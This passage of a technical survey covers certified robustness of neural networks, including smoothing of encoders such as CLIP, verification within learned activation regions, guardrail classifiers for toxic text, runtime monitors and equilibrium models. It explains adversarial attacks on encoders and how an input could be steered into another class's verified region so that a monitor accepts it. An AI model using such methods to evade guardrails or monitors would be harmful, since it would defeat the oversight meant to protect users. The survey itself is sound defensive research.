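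SABRE, the program by Fukuda and colleagues, tightens the bound by splitting on the sign of Δz:

- If Δz₁ ≤ 0, then Δh₁ ≤ 0, and the sum is at most 0.2.
- If Δz₁ ≥ 0 and Δz₂ ≤ 0, the sum is at most Δz₁, which is at most 0.2.
- If both are at least 0, the sum is at most Δz₁ + Δz₂ = 2Δx₁, which is again at most 0.2.

By symmetry, the sum also cannot fall by more than 0.2. These three cases prove that the margins of any two inputs this close differ by at most 0.2.

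An earlier program that tracks differences without splitting solved 115 of 817 problems. SABRE solved 204 more, while two methods that split on the states of individual neurons solved 93 and 98 more. SABRE's lead was largest on the aircraft networks, where it solved 67 additional problems and the other two methods solved 12 and 9. On CIFAR-10 it solved 23 additional problems, fewer than the 28 and 31 they solved. It was far behind at ε = 1/256 but ahead at 3/256, and Fukuda and colleagues attribute the weak result to the network's many unstable neurons.

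SABRE is also incomplete. A positive Δz doesn't determine whether either neuron is active, so Δh can still lie anywhere between 0 and Δz. The largest network tested had 9,518 neurons. For images, Ω was a small box around one picture, so calling those results "global" overstates their scope.

### Smoothing the encoder

Encoders such as CLIP are much larger. For these, Xia and colleagues adapted randomized smoothing, which the previous section applied to class labels. Their Feature-Space Smoothing starts from an encoder h with outputs of length 1 and defines a smoothed encoder h̄(x) as the average of h(x + η) over Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ. The guarantee depends on a score between 0 and 1,

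S(x) = ½(1 + average of cos(h(x + η), h(x))),

which is 1 if noise never changes the representation. Their theorem concerns every x′ within Euclidean distance ε of x. If Φ⁻¹(S(x)) is greater than ε/σ, then

cos(h̄(x′), h(x)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S(x)) − ε/σ) − 1.

The proof has four steps:

1. Keep h(x) fixed and give every input t the value ½(1 + cos(h(t), h(x))). This value lies between 0 and 1, like the probability of a class.
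2. Average the value over noise around x′. The smoothing argument applies to any function with values between 0 and 1, so Φ⁻¹ of this average is at most ε/σ lower than at x.
3. Because the vectors have length 1, their cosines are inner products. The average from step 2 therefore equals ½(1 + the inner product of h̄(x′) and h(x)).
4. An average of unit vectors has length at most 1. Dividing a positive inner product by that length to get the cosine cannot make it smaller.

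If the average similarity under noise is 0.9, then S = 0.95. With σ = 0.5, the guaranteed similarity is 0.75 at ε = 0.25 and stays above 0.5 up to ε = 0.49. The guarantee at ε = 0 is 0.9 rather than 1 because the theorem compares the smoothed encoder with the original one.

Smoothing can also bound how far a representation moves. If an encoder outputs unit vectors, their average over Gaussian input noise with standard deviation σ moves by at most about 0.8ε/σ when the input moves by ε. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) uses a smoothed encoder with a Lipschitz bound to certify classifiers that learn from a few examples.

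Existing encoders react strongly to noise, so their scores are low. Xia and colleagues leave the encoder unchanged and add a two-part module. A denoiser with about 10 million parameters cleans the image before it enters the encoder, and a second network corrects the resulting features. Training brings the corrected features closer to those the original encoder produces for the clean image. This also guards against collapse, because a module that always returned the same vector would match few of these targets.

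The table shows results for three image encoders with σ = 0.5, on 2,500 ImageNet photographs. The radius is the average distance within which the similarity provably stays above 0.5. The other columns show the share of images whose similarity stays above 0.5 with the module in place, first as proven and then as measured under an attack designed to minimise the similarity using full knowledge of the system.

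| Encoder | Radius without module | Radius with module | Proved at ε = 0.5 | Attacked at ε = 0.5 | Attacked at ε = 2 | Attacked at ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 37.2% | 100% | 98.0% | 58.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 56.4% | 100% | 97.0% | 45.8% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 22.0% | 92.2% | 30.2% | 5.0% |

The module makes a large difference, but the radii remain small. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image alters each pixel value by only a third of a colour step. The feature certificates behind the "proved" figures have no stated confidence level, because Xia and colleagues computed each radius from an estimate of S based on 10,000 noisy copies of the image. For the ordinary smoothed classifier in their comparison, they used a lower confidence bound.

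### From similarity to predictions

How much similarity is enough depends on the task. Suppose an image's representation has similarity a to the correct caption and b to a competing one, and the two captions have similarity ρ to each other. The correct caption stays ahead as long as the representation's similarity to the original exceeds

γ = √(1 − (a − b)² / (2(1 − ρ))).

γ is the similarity between the original representation and the nearest direction at which the captions tie. With a = 0.30, b = 0.25 and ρ = 0.8, γ is 0.997, so even a slight shift could change the result. For two unrelated classes with ρ = 0, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, γ is only 0.82.

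Caption retrieval is therefore hard to certify. With σ = 0.25, CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 56.1 per cent of clean images, but Xia and colleagues could certify this at ε = 0.25 for only 10.8 per cent. For SigLIP 2, the figures were 67.7 and 20.6 per cent.

Their ImageNet classifiers did much better, with certified accuracies at ε = 0.5 of 71 to 81 per cent, about the same as ordinary randomized smoothing. However, the encoder certificates alone cannot explain these results. With SigLIP 2 they certified 64 per cent of predictions at ε = 1, but under their formula the encoder's scores allow that radius for fewer than 20 per cent of images, even with the most favourable classifier. The figures presumably come from smoothing the trained classifier's output vector, in which case each new classifier needs its own certificate.

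The answers of models that respond in free text have no certificate, so Xia and colleagues only tested these models. Under one attack on LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, smoothing raised classification accuracy from 3.8 to 87.2 per cent. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 colour steps, which on a 224 × 224 image can add up to a Euclidean distance of 24. That is about 50 times the certified radii, so the theorem doesn't explain the improvement.

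### Knowledge continuity

All these bounds for continuous inputs need a distance between inputs, and text has no natural one. "I am happy" and "I am sad" differ by one word, which matters for judging mood but not for analysing grammar. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, therefore measure distance between hidden representations. Let ℓ(x) be the model's loss on a data point x, a number that is larger the worse its answer. The volatility of x at a layer is

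v(x) = average over other data points x′ of |ℓ(x) − ℓ(x′)| / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖.

The network is κ-knowledge continuous at that layer if the average of v(x) over the data is below κ. This average resembles a Lipschitz constant for the layers above h, but it measures changes in the loss instead of the output and is an average instead of a maximum. Knowledge continuity doesn't limit how far a change in the input moves the representation. That still requires Lipschitz bounds on the layers below h, which standard transformers do not have.

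The main theorem of Sun and colleagues takes a set A of data points and considers a random data point whose representation lies within δ of A. It bounds the probability that this point's loss differs, on average, by more than η from the losses in the data. If distances at the layer have no upper limit, the stated bound is

κδ / (η(1 − P(A))),

where P(A) is the share of the data in A.

This bound fails in a simple case. Suppose a model is wrong (a loss of 1) on a tight cluster of 1 per cent of texts and right (a loss of 0) on all others, which lie at a distance of 1 from the cluster. The average volatility is then about 0.02. If A is the cluster and δ and η are both ½, the formula gives a probability of about 2 per cent. The true probability is 100 per cent, because every text within ½ of A belongs to the cluster and its loss differs from those of other texts by 0.99 on average. An average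 over the data can be very low even when the model fails throughout a rare region, and attackers look for such regions.

Volatility also depends on scale. Multiplying a representation by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 reduces the volatility to a tenth without changing any prediction. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the property becomes trivial if the distance places all inputs far apart, which is the reverse of the collapse problem.

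The measure may still be a useful diagnostic. Across several language models, average volatility accounted for 35 per cent of the variation in the success rate of TextFooler, an attack that replaces words. Penalising volatility during training raised GPT-2's accuracy on movie reviews under this attack from 63.9 to 87.8 per cent, without reducing its accuracy on unaltered reviews. On a harder language task the gains were at most a few percentage points.

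### Attacks on embeddings

An attack on the embedding searches for the input change that moves the representation farthest, without using any label. The distance it finds is a lower bound on the smallest valid δ, just as an attack on a classifier limits its provable margin. In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) ran such an attack on DINO and DINOv2, two families of image encoders, changing each pixel value by at most 8 colour steps. The accuracy of a linear classifier on top of a DINOv2 encoder fell from 98 to 4 per cent on CIFAR-10, although the attack did not use the classifier. Programs that label every pixel of an image also failed almost completely.

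An attacker can also steer the representation towards a chosen target. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) reports an average success rate of 99.9 per cent against image search with ten encoders when the attacker's images came from the same dataset as the search task. The rate was 79.6 per cent when the task used a dataset of animal pictures. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, defend against similar attacks by combining three encoders and weighting their answers by confidence, but they do not prove a bound on how far an attack can shift the representation.

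An encoder that resists embedding attacks can still be vulnerable to attacks on the classifier that uses it. Kowalczuk and colleagues also tested a DINO encoder fine-tuned to keep the representations of altered images close to those of the originals. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy was 91 per cent on clean images and 73 per cent under the embedding attack, but only 2 per cent under an attack aimed at the classifier. The embedding attack maximises the size of the shift in the representation, but a smaller shift in a direction to which the classifier is sensitive can do more damage. A proved bound δ on the shift, with Kδ smaller than the classifier's margin, would rule out both attacks, because the classifier receives the image only through its representation.

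## Proving that activations stay inside a learned region

A bound on the shift only keeps a representation close to its starting point, whereas a region learned from data relates that point to the representations of other real inputs. If a verifier proves a property of the whole region where the activations of ordinary road scenes lie, the result can cover many scenes at once, not just inputs close to one photograph.

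### From a thin surface to a region with volume

This approach starts from the manifold assumption, which is that real inputs lie on smooth surfaces, or manifolds, of much lower dimension than the input space (Jin and Rinard, 2020, *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*). A ReLU network maps such a surface to one in activation space whose dimension is no higher. Nobody knows the exact surface for natural images, and the available samples are too sparse to trace it. Jin and Rinard calculate that even if each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 filled a ball of radius 0.25, the images could not cover a 16-dimensional space, and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions.

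If the learned region is a surface, small input changes usually move activations off it. Suppose all real inputs to the small network from earlier sections have x₂ = 0 and x₁ between 0 and 1. Both activations then equal x₁, so the representations lie on the diagonal h₁ = h₂. If an attacker changes the input (0.5, 0) to (0.5, ε), the representation becomes (0.5 + ε, 0.5 − ε), which is off the diagonal however small ε is.

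A provable claim therefore needs a region with some thickness. For a surface M, Jin and Rinard define the thickened surface

M_ε = { x : ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε for some y in M }.

A Lipschitz constant is enough to prove that activations stay within a thickened surface in activation space. If the layers up to h stretch distances by at most a factor of L, every input in M_ε is represented within Lε of the representation of some point in M. In the example, L is √2 and the changed representation is exactly √2 ε from the diagonal, so a thinner band would not contain it. Jin and Rinard also warn that training a network to vary smoothly along the surface doesn't make it stable, because such training controls an average over the data, while stability depends on the worst case near each input.

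Some architectures force activations to stay exactly within a region. An encoder that divides its output vector by the vector's length always produces a point on a sphere, and a decoder that builds images from five numbers can only produce images on a surface of at most five dimensions. A network that repeatedly updates its state may have a forward-invariant set, which the state never leaves once inside. But this confinement doesn't show that an input is realistic, since the encoder also maps random noise onto the sphere.

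### The two parts of a proof

In the small network, the tightest possible region is the triangle of reachable activations, where h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2. Splitting on the signs of z₁ and z₂ can prove that activations stay inside this triangle. Intervals and linear bounds cannot, because intervals give the whole square from 0 to 2 and linear bounds give only h₁ + h₂ ≤ 3.

The same approach works for any polytope, a region with flat faces. Each face corresponds to a linear inequality in the activations, and the verifier bounds the left-hand side as if it were the network's output. A region made of several separate pieces is harder to verify, because different inputs may produce activations in different pieces.

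The region doesn't have to fit the activations tightly. The last layer gives a positive margin wherever h₁ + h₂ is below 2.5, so showing that activations stay within h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2.4 would also prove the network robust. Any such proof must show that the lower layers send every input in S into the region R, and that the upper layers give the right answer everywhere in R. Most work on learned regions proves only the second claim, and either tests the first on data or checks it while the network runs.

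### Boxes and polytopes around recorded activations

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, studied a network from Audi that reads camera images and computes the next waypoint for a car. When they allowed every possible image, the verifier always found counterexamples, but no camera would record them; some, for example, had no texture. They therefore ran the network on training images from a stretch of German motorway, recorded the activations of a layer near the output, and enclosed them in a polytope. They then used mixed-integer programming to verify the later layers for activations inside it.

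They also had to express conditions such as "the road bends to the right", which nobody can write as constraints on pixels, so they trained a second, small network to detect the condition from the same activations. They proved that the main network never outputs steering far to the left at any point in the polytope where the detector detects a right-hand bend. They could not prove that the main network never outputs driving straight ahead in a right-hand bend. The proof does not cover bends that the detector misses. For other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the detector did little better than chance, probably because layers close to the output no longer contain that information.

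Boxes were often too loose, so Cheng and colleagues also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. How much this helps depends on the data. For the inputs with x₂ = 0, the box is the square from 0 to 1, but the difference between h₁ and h₂ is always 0, so adding this constraint leaves exactly the diagonal. For the triangle, the difference ranges from −2 to 2, which excludes no part of its box. To tighten that box, one would have to record the smallest and largest sum of h₁ and h₂.

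### Activation patterns

A region can also be described by which neurons are active. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) define a neural activation pattern as a list of neurons that must be active and neurons that must be inactive, with the rest left free. They find a pattern for each class as follows:

1. Run the network on all training images of the class and count how often each neuron is active.
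2. Require a neuron to be active if it was active for at least a share δ of the images.
3. Require it to be inactive if it was active for at most a share 1 − δ.

The verifier doesn't need a case split for any neuron whose state the pattern specifies. If the pattern in the small network requires both neurons to be active, the margin is 2.5 − 2x₁. This is positive throughout the input box but negative at (2, 0), which is outside it, so a proof may need limits on the input as well as the pattern. For images, the range of pixel values provides these limits.

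The table adds up the counts that Geng and colleagues report for the 10,000 test images of handwritten digits.

| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 97% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 78% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 29% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 8% | 0 |

Coverage falls so quickly because the procedure tests each neuron separately. With δ = 0.95, each required state holds for at least 95 per cent of the training images of the class, but only 29 per cent of test images have all the required states at once.

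Geng and colleagues used Marabou to prove that, at δ = 0.99, the network labels every input that follows the pattern for the digit 1 as a 1, however far the input is from any known image. Of the 1,135 test images of ones, 959 (84 per cent) follow the pattern. This percentage applies only to the digit 1, although the paper's abstract presents it as a figure for the whole dataset. Geng and colleagues also proved that no input can follow the patterns of two different digits at δ = 0.99. At δ = 1, they could construct such an input for every pair of digits.

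In another experiment, they took seven digit images with known counterexamples and considered only the inputs in the surrounding box that follow the pattern. With δ = 0.99, they verified all seven at ε = 0.05 and six at ε = 0.3. This does not make the network robust, because the counterexamples are still in the box and an attacker can use inputs that break the pattern. The results were weaker on CIFAR-10, where no pattern exists at δ = 1. At ε = 0.12 and δ = 0.9, they verified three of seven images, each against only one rival class.

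Many of the required neuron states are unnecessary. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) free one neuron at a time and keep it free if Marabou can still complete the proof. Removing requirements enlarges the region. They measured the effect in the aircraft system, on the part of a head-on encounter where the advice is a weak left turn. Robust boxes around three reference points covered 4 per cent of it, and a pattern learned from the same points covered 11 per cent. A pattern learned from the whole region covered 26 per cent, or 32 per cent after they removed unnecessary requirements. For VGG-19, a large image classifier, they could only estimate which neurons matter, because verifying the resulting patterns was impractical.

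### Images from a generative model

A generative model offers another way to describe realistic inputs. Its decoder turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into an image. Moving in a straight line from one code to another can turn a head in the image or add a moustache, which changes some pixels by far more than a small ℓ∞ box allows.

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, verified networks on all the images along such a line. Convex relaxations fail here because the images form a curved path. Any convex set that contains the two end images also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, which is a meaningless overlay of the two.

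The program ApproxLine stores the path as a chain of line segments. An affine layer maps each segment to another segment, and a ReLU can bend a segment only where a neuron changes sign, so the program cuts it there. To keep the number of segments manageable, it replaces groups of short neighbouring segments with boxes. It also records what fraction of the original line each piece represents, so it can bound the fraction on which a property holds.

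Mirman and colleagues applied ApproxLine to a decoder with 74,128 neurons, followed by a detector of 40 facial attributes with 24,676 neurons. For pairs of celebrity photographs, they bounded the share of the line between the two on which the detector was correct. The upper and lower bounds differed by less than 0.002 on average and took under 30 seconds to compute. They also proved that at least 32 of the 40 attributes stayed the same along the whole line between a photograph and its mirror image, with each of four decoders. When they added a moustache, 30 attributes provably stayed the same, including "bald" and "young". The detector's answer for "no beard" was correct on between 83.522 and 83.528 per cent of the line.

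The meaning of such a result depends on which network one trusts. If the decoder is reliable, a failure indicates an error in the detector, and vice versa. If neither is reliable, the proof shows only that the two networks agree.

Kaulen and colleagues describe two competition benchmarks of this kind. In the first, a generative model slants a handwritten digit, and the verifier must prove that a classifier labels the digit correctly for every code in a ball around the average slant. In the second, a generator draws a road scene from a requested distance to the car ahead and four random numbers. Another network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The input is five numbers instead of thousands of pixels, but the verifier must also analyse the generator. Because the two networks were trained together, they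 could share an error that would appear only in real photographs.

### Boxes around sentences

Text poses a different problem, because sentences are isolated points in embedding space and most points between them correspond to no sentence. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) calls this the embedding gap. A verifier may prove that a small ball around a sentence's embedding is safe even though the ball contains no other sentence's embedding.

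They therefore build regions from sentences that mean the same thing, and four of them turned the method into a competition benchmark, safeNLP:

1. Take a sentence, such as a question about whether the user is talking to a chatbot, and generate variants with typing errors, changed words and new phrasings.
2. Turn each variant into an embedding, which in safeNLP has 30 numbers.
3. Draw the smallest box that contains all the embeddings.
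4. Prove that a classifier assigns every point in the box to the right class.

The benchmark has 1,080 such boxes, from one dataset about chatbots disclosing that they are not human and another of medical questions. The classifiers have a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. The proof starts from the embedding, so it doesn't cover the much larger language model that computes the embedding.

A convex hull would fit the variants more closely than a box, but the time to compute it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Zonotopes take less time to compute, but most leading verifiers do not accept them as input. Casadio and colleagues instead rotate the data so that the directions of greatest variation line up with the axes, then draw the box. For the points on the diagonal in the small network, rotating by 45 degrees shrinks the box from a square to the line segment the points lie on.

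One measure of a verified region's usefulness is its generalisability, the share of newly generated variants whose embeddings fall inside it. Small balls around single sentences are easy to verify but contain few new variants, while large balls contain more but are hard to verify. Boxes built from variants did better on both counts. Training the classifier on the worst points inside the boxes increased the number of proofs without reducing generalisability.

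The variants can change the meaning of the original sentence. A language model rephrased a message asking whether the other party was human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If the embedding of this variant lies in a verified box, the classifier will provably misclassify it as asking whether the other party is human.

### Guardrail classifiers

Guardrail classifiers screen the text that goes into and comes out of language models for harmful content. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained three of them, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and tried to prove that they flag everything in a region of toxic text. The region lies in the last hidden layer. There, the classification head computes the score σ(w·h + b), where σ is the sigmoid function, and flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Because the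 sigmoid always increases, the lowest score over a box l ≤ h ≤ u is σ(z), with

z = b + Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ).

If this score is above τ, the classifier flags every point in the box. The formula is the interval bound from earlier, and it is exact here because the head has only one affine layer. It also works for a rotated box if the weights are rotated the same way.

Kezins and colleagues built the regions from the activations of 10,000 toxic texts, using either one rotated box or several boxes around clusters. They could not prove, for any of the three classifiers, that either version contained only activations scoring at or above the threshold. They found that some of the 10,000 texts score below it, so any region containing those texts would fail, and the result gives little information about the space between the recorded texts. Running the classifier on the texts would have exposed these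 failures without verification.

Many new texts also fell outside the boxes. For Llama, a single box around 9,900 toxic texts contained only 23 of 100 others. Kezins and colleagues conclude that Llama's representations of toxic text are widely spread, but the number of dimensions explains part of the result. In any one direction, a new text has only about a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of the earlier ones. But Llama's representation has 4,096 directions, so a new text would fall outside the range in about 0.8 of them on average, and a text is outside the box if it is out of range in even one direction.

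As an alternative, they fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the activations. For a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, the value w·h + b follows a bell curve with mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw, so a formula gives the share of the distribution that the classifier flags. The table compares this share with the results on 100 toxic test texts. The lower threshold is the highest one that flags all 100 texts, and for Llama it equals the usual threshold.

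| Classifier | Test texts flagged | Gaussian share flagged | Gaussian share at the lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86% | 55% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 80% | 80% |

Llama caught every test text but has a lower Gaussian share than GPT-2, so the shares may reflect how well the Gaussians fit as much as how good the classifiers are. The shares are exact for the fitted distribution but are not proofs about real texts. Kezins and colleagues also analysed only the classification head. The transformer below it does nearly all the computation, and their method does not bound how far a rewording can move the transformer's activations.

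### Checking the region while the network runs

A proof about R gives no guarantee when the activations lie outside R, but a monitor can detect this. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a simple monitor that stores the smallest and largest value of each neuron on the training data, widens each range slightly, and raises an alarm if any neuron leaves its range. If a verifier has proved that the upper layers give safe outputs whenever every monitored neuron stays within its widened range, then every input, including an adversarial one, either produces a safe output or raises the alarm. The system still needs a safe way to respond to an alarm.

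A network's confidence is a poor substitute for checking whether its activations stay inside a learned region. When Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan showed a digit classifier 10,000 pictures of clothing, it classified about 4,000 of them as digits with a probability of at least 0.95.

Monitors use different shapes to represent the learned region. *Outside the Box* (2019) draws several boxes for each class and rejects an input whose activations lie outside them. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) uses patterns of active and inactive neurons and calls the accepted set a comfort zone, which can include patterns that differ from a recorded one in a few neurons. An ellipsoid can account for neurons whose activations rise and fall together. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) considers zonotopes and polyhedra but uses boxes,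 partly because they take little memory to store and little time to check.

More tolerant monitors raise fewer false alarms, but the proof has to cover everything they accept. One method in the 2023 tutorial allows a few neurons to leave their ranges without raising an alarm. A proof for the original box does not cover the extra inputs this method accepts. A verifier can also rule out false alarms near a given input. If it proves that every input in S has activations in R, no input in S can trigger the monitor.

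### When the region does not match the data

The main objection to all these methods is that a learned region only approximates the true data manifold. It may contain activations that no real input produces, and one of these can make a proof fail even though the network handles all real inputs correctly. It may also leave out activations that real inputs produce, and the proof then doesn't apply to those inputs.

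The objection matters for a guarantee about all ordinary inputs, but not for robustness around a given input, where a complete proof holds however R was found. With a monitor, the guarantee holds only while the alarm is silent, so its practical value depends on how often the alarm sounds. Coverage of new data, such as the 84 per cent for the digit 1, gives an estimate of this, but only for inputs that resemble the test data. *RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar assumption. Its system checks whether a robot's plan obeys a rule and estimates the probability that the verdict is correct from the plan's position in a learned space, without proving that activations stay inside a region.

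Even a region that covers the data well leaves one kind of error undetected. The proof for the digit 1 guarantees that the network labels every input with that pattern as a 1, but not that the image shows a 1. At δ = 0.99, there were 24 cases in which a test image followed the pattern of a digit other than its own label. An attacker could try to cause this error by changing an image until its activations enter the verified region of another class. The monitor would then accept the image, and the proof would guarantee the wrong label. To rule this out for a given image, the verifier has to prove that every input in S has activations inside the region of the correct class.

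## Networks defined by a fixed point

The networks considered so far compute a representation by sending the input through a fixed number of layers. A deep equilibrium model, an architecture from 2019, has a single layer f, and its representation is a vector z that solves

z = f(x, z).

In the usual form, f(x, z) = ReLU(Wz + Ux + b), and a final affine layer turns z into class scores. Here z is the representation, not the input to a ReLU. A solver can find z by starting at 0 and applying f repeatedly until z stops changing, which amounts to running an infinitely deep network with identical layers. Training takes little memory because the gradient depends only on the fixed point, so the program need not store earlier values of z.

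Since there is no last layer, a verifier cannot simply propagate bounds until it reaches the output. The equation may also have no solution or several, and then x alone does not determine the output. A robustness proof therefore has to show that, for every input in the perturbation set,

- a fixed point exists,
- there is only one,
- the solver reaches it, and
- it lies close enough to the original fixed point to keep the label.

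### Layers that shrink distances

All four are easy to show for a contraction, a layer that shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a constant factor r below 1. Take a network with one neuron:

z = ReLU(0.5z + x).

ReLU never increases a distance, so each application of the layer at least halves the distance between two states. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, such a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application converges to it from any starting state. With x = 1, the solver goes from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, then approaches 2. The fixed point is 2x for positive x and 0 otherwise.

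The contraction also limits how far the fixed point can move. Suppose x changes by ε and the fixed point moves by δ. The new input changes the layer's output by at most ε, and the new state changes it by at most another 0.5δ. So δ ≤ ε + 0.5δ, which gives δ ≤ 2ε. In general, a contraction with factor r gives δ ≤ kε/(1 − r), where k is the layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to x. The network is robust if the margin is large enough that a shift of this size cannot change the prediction.

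In practice, layers are seldom contractions. In *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, Sato and Iiduka (2026) rebuilt a multi-resolution image classifier so that its designer can set an upper limit L on the layer's Lipschitz constant. The biggest obstacle was normalisation, which divides features by their standard deviation and can magnify differences more than 300-fold when the features are nearly equal, so they subtracted only the mean. They also limited the norms of the convolutions, reduced the slope of the ReLUs and replaced sums of branches with weighted averages.

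On CIFAR-10, the original model had an accuracy of 93.2 per cent, and its solver used all 18 permitted steps on test images. With L = 0.03, accuracy was 90.5 per cent and the solver took two steps. When L is this small, the state hardly influences its own update, so the model is close to an ordinary network that applies its layer twice. With L = 1.0, just outside the guarantee, accuracy was 91.4 per cent and the solver took about five steps.

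### A weaker condition

Some layers have a unique and stable fixed point without being contractions. Consider

z = ReLU(−2z + x).

For positive x, the only fixed point is x/3. But with x = 1, plain iteration from 0 alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Even if it starts at 0.34, it moves away from the fixed point 1/3, because each step doubles the error.

Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, replaced the contraction requirement with a condition that covers this case. For some m > 0, every vector v must satisfy

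v·(v − Wv) ≥ m‖v‖².

With one neuron, m is 1 − W, so any weight below 1 is allowed, however negative.

The condition yields uniqueness and a sensitivity bound together. Take two inputs that differ by Δx and fixed points that differ by Δz. The values entering the ReLUs differ by WΔz + UΔx. The slope inequality behind LipSDP then gives

Δz·(WΔz + UΔx − Δz) ≥ 0,

so Δz·UΔx ≥ Δz·(Δz − WΔz) ≥ m‖Δz‖², and therefore

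‖Δz‖ ≤ (‖U‖/m) ‖Δx‖.

Equal inputs have equal fixed points. The bound is 2 for the first example, where m = 0.5, and 1/3 for the second, where m = 3. Both bounds are exact for positive x.

To reach the fixed point, the solver takes smaller steps:

z ← ReLU((1 − α)z + α(Wz + Ux + b)).

This does not change the fixed point, and the iteration converges if α is below 2m/‖I − W‖². In the second example, α must be below 2/3, and α = 1/3 reaches the fixed point x/3 in a single step. Another method, Peaceman–Rachford splitting, converges for every positive α but requires inverting a matrix.

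Training often pushes W outside the permitted range. Winston and Kolter therefore write W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ, which satisfies the condition for any matrices A and B, and train A and B instead of W. These networks are called monDEQs.

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, relaxed the condition by giving each neuron its own positive weight in the inner product. For example, the network z₁ = ReLU(10z₂ + x₁), z₂ = ReLU(x₂) has one solution, because one can compute z₂ first. It fails the original condition at v = (1, 1) but satisfies the relaxed one if the second neuron's weight is raised to 30. Revay and colleagues also gave a formula for W that guarantees a chosen Lipschitz bound γ on the map from x to the scores. If the second example outputs z directly, their condition holds for every γ above 1/3, so the bound is again exact.

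### Why simple intervals fail

A single sensitivity bound is often too coarse for an ℓ∞ box, so a verifier might instead run the solver on sets. Suppose x lies between 0.9 and 1.1 in the second example. The fixed points then fill the range from 0.30 to 0.37. Starting from z = 0, applying the layer once in interval arithmetic gives [0.9, 1.1]. The next step gives [0, 0], and the results alternate between these two intervals from then on. Neither interval contains any of the fixed points, so a verifier that stopped after some number of steps would be unsound.

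The standard remedy in program analysis is to keep the union of all states seen so far. The interval then settles at [0, 1.1], which is correct but more than 16 times too wide. It must include every state the solver passes through, although only the last one affects the answer.

### Detecting containment

*Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) avoids the union. Its verifier, Craft, applies a bounded version of one solver step to a region of states and checks whether the result lies inside that region.

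With α = 0.1, the solver step for the second example is z ← ReLU(0.7z + 0.1x). It maps the interval [0.2, 0.5] to [0.23, 0.46], which lies inside it. That is enough to prove that [0.23, 0.46] contains the fixed point of every x between 0.9 and 1.1:

1. Choose any such x and run the real solver from a point in [0.23, 0.46].
2. Every step stays in the interval, because the bounded step covers everything the real one can do.
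3. The solver converges to the unique fixed point from any start.
4. The interval is closed, so it contains the limit.

The third step relies on the monotone condition. Without it, containment in a convex region would still prove, by Brouwer's theorem, that the region contains a fixed point of the equilibrium model. But there could be other fixed points outside the region, and the solver might converge to one of those or fail to converge.

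After containment, Craft keeps applying the bounded step to tighten the region. This is sound because the solver maps each fixed point to itself, so no step can remove one from the region. In the example, the next interval is [0.251, 0.432], and the intervals approach the exact range.

The starting region must be large enough for a later region to fall inside the one before it. Starting from [0, 0], the intervals are [0.09, 0.11], [0.153, 0.187], and so on, and none lies inside the one before. Craft starts at the fixed point of the unaltered input and deliberately enlarges the region as it goes. When Müller and colleagues switched off this enlargement, Craft found containment for 50 of 100 images instead of all 100.

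Boxes are too imprecise for larger networks. An analysis using them reached containment for every image but proved none robust. Zonotopes are more precise, but each iteration adds variables, and checking exactly whether one zonotope lies inside another is intractable in high dimension. Craft therefore uses a zonotope with only as many variables as there are neurons, plus a box for the remaining error. This restriction allows a sufficient test for containment that requires little more than a matrix inversion.

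The choice of solver affects soundness as well as precision. On one network, Craft with the damped solver alone reported 26 images as robust, but these results are not proofs because it found containment only at step sizes for which nobody has shown that the solver converges. When Craft used Peaceman–Rachford splitting until containment and the damped solver afterwards, it produced valid proofs for 30 images.

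Müller and colleagues tested Craft on the first 100 test images of each dataset. On a convolutional digit classifier with 648 neurons in z, Craft proved 68 images robust at ε = 0.05, while 80 withstood an attack. On a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with 800 neurons, it proved 29 images robust at ε = 2/255, taking 41 seconds per image, while 32 withstood an attack. The gap on CIFAR-10 is small, but the classifier is weak, labelling only 55 of the 100 unperturbed images correctly.

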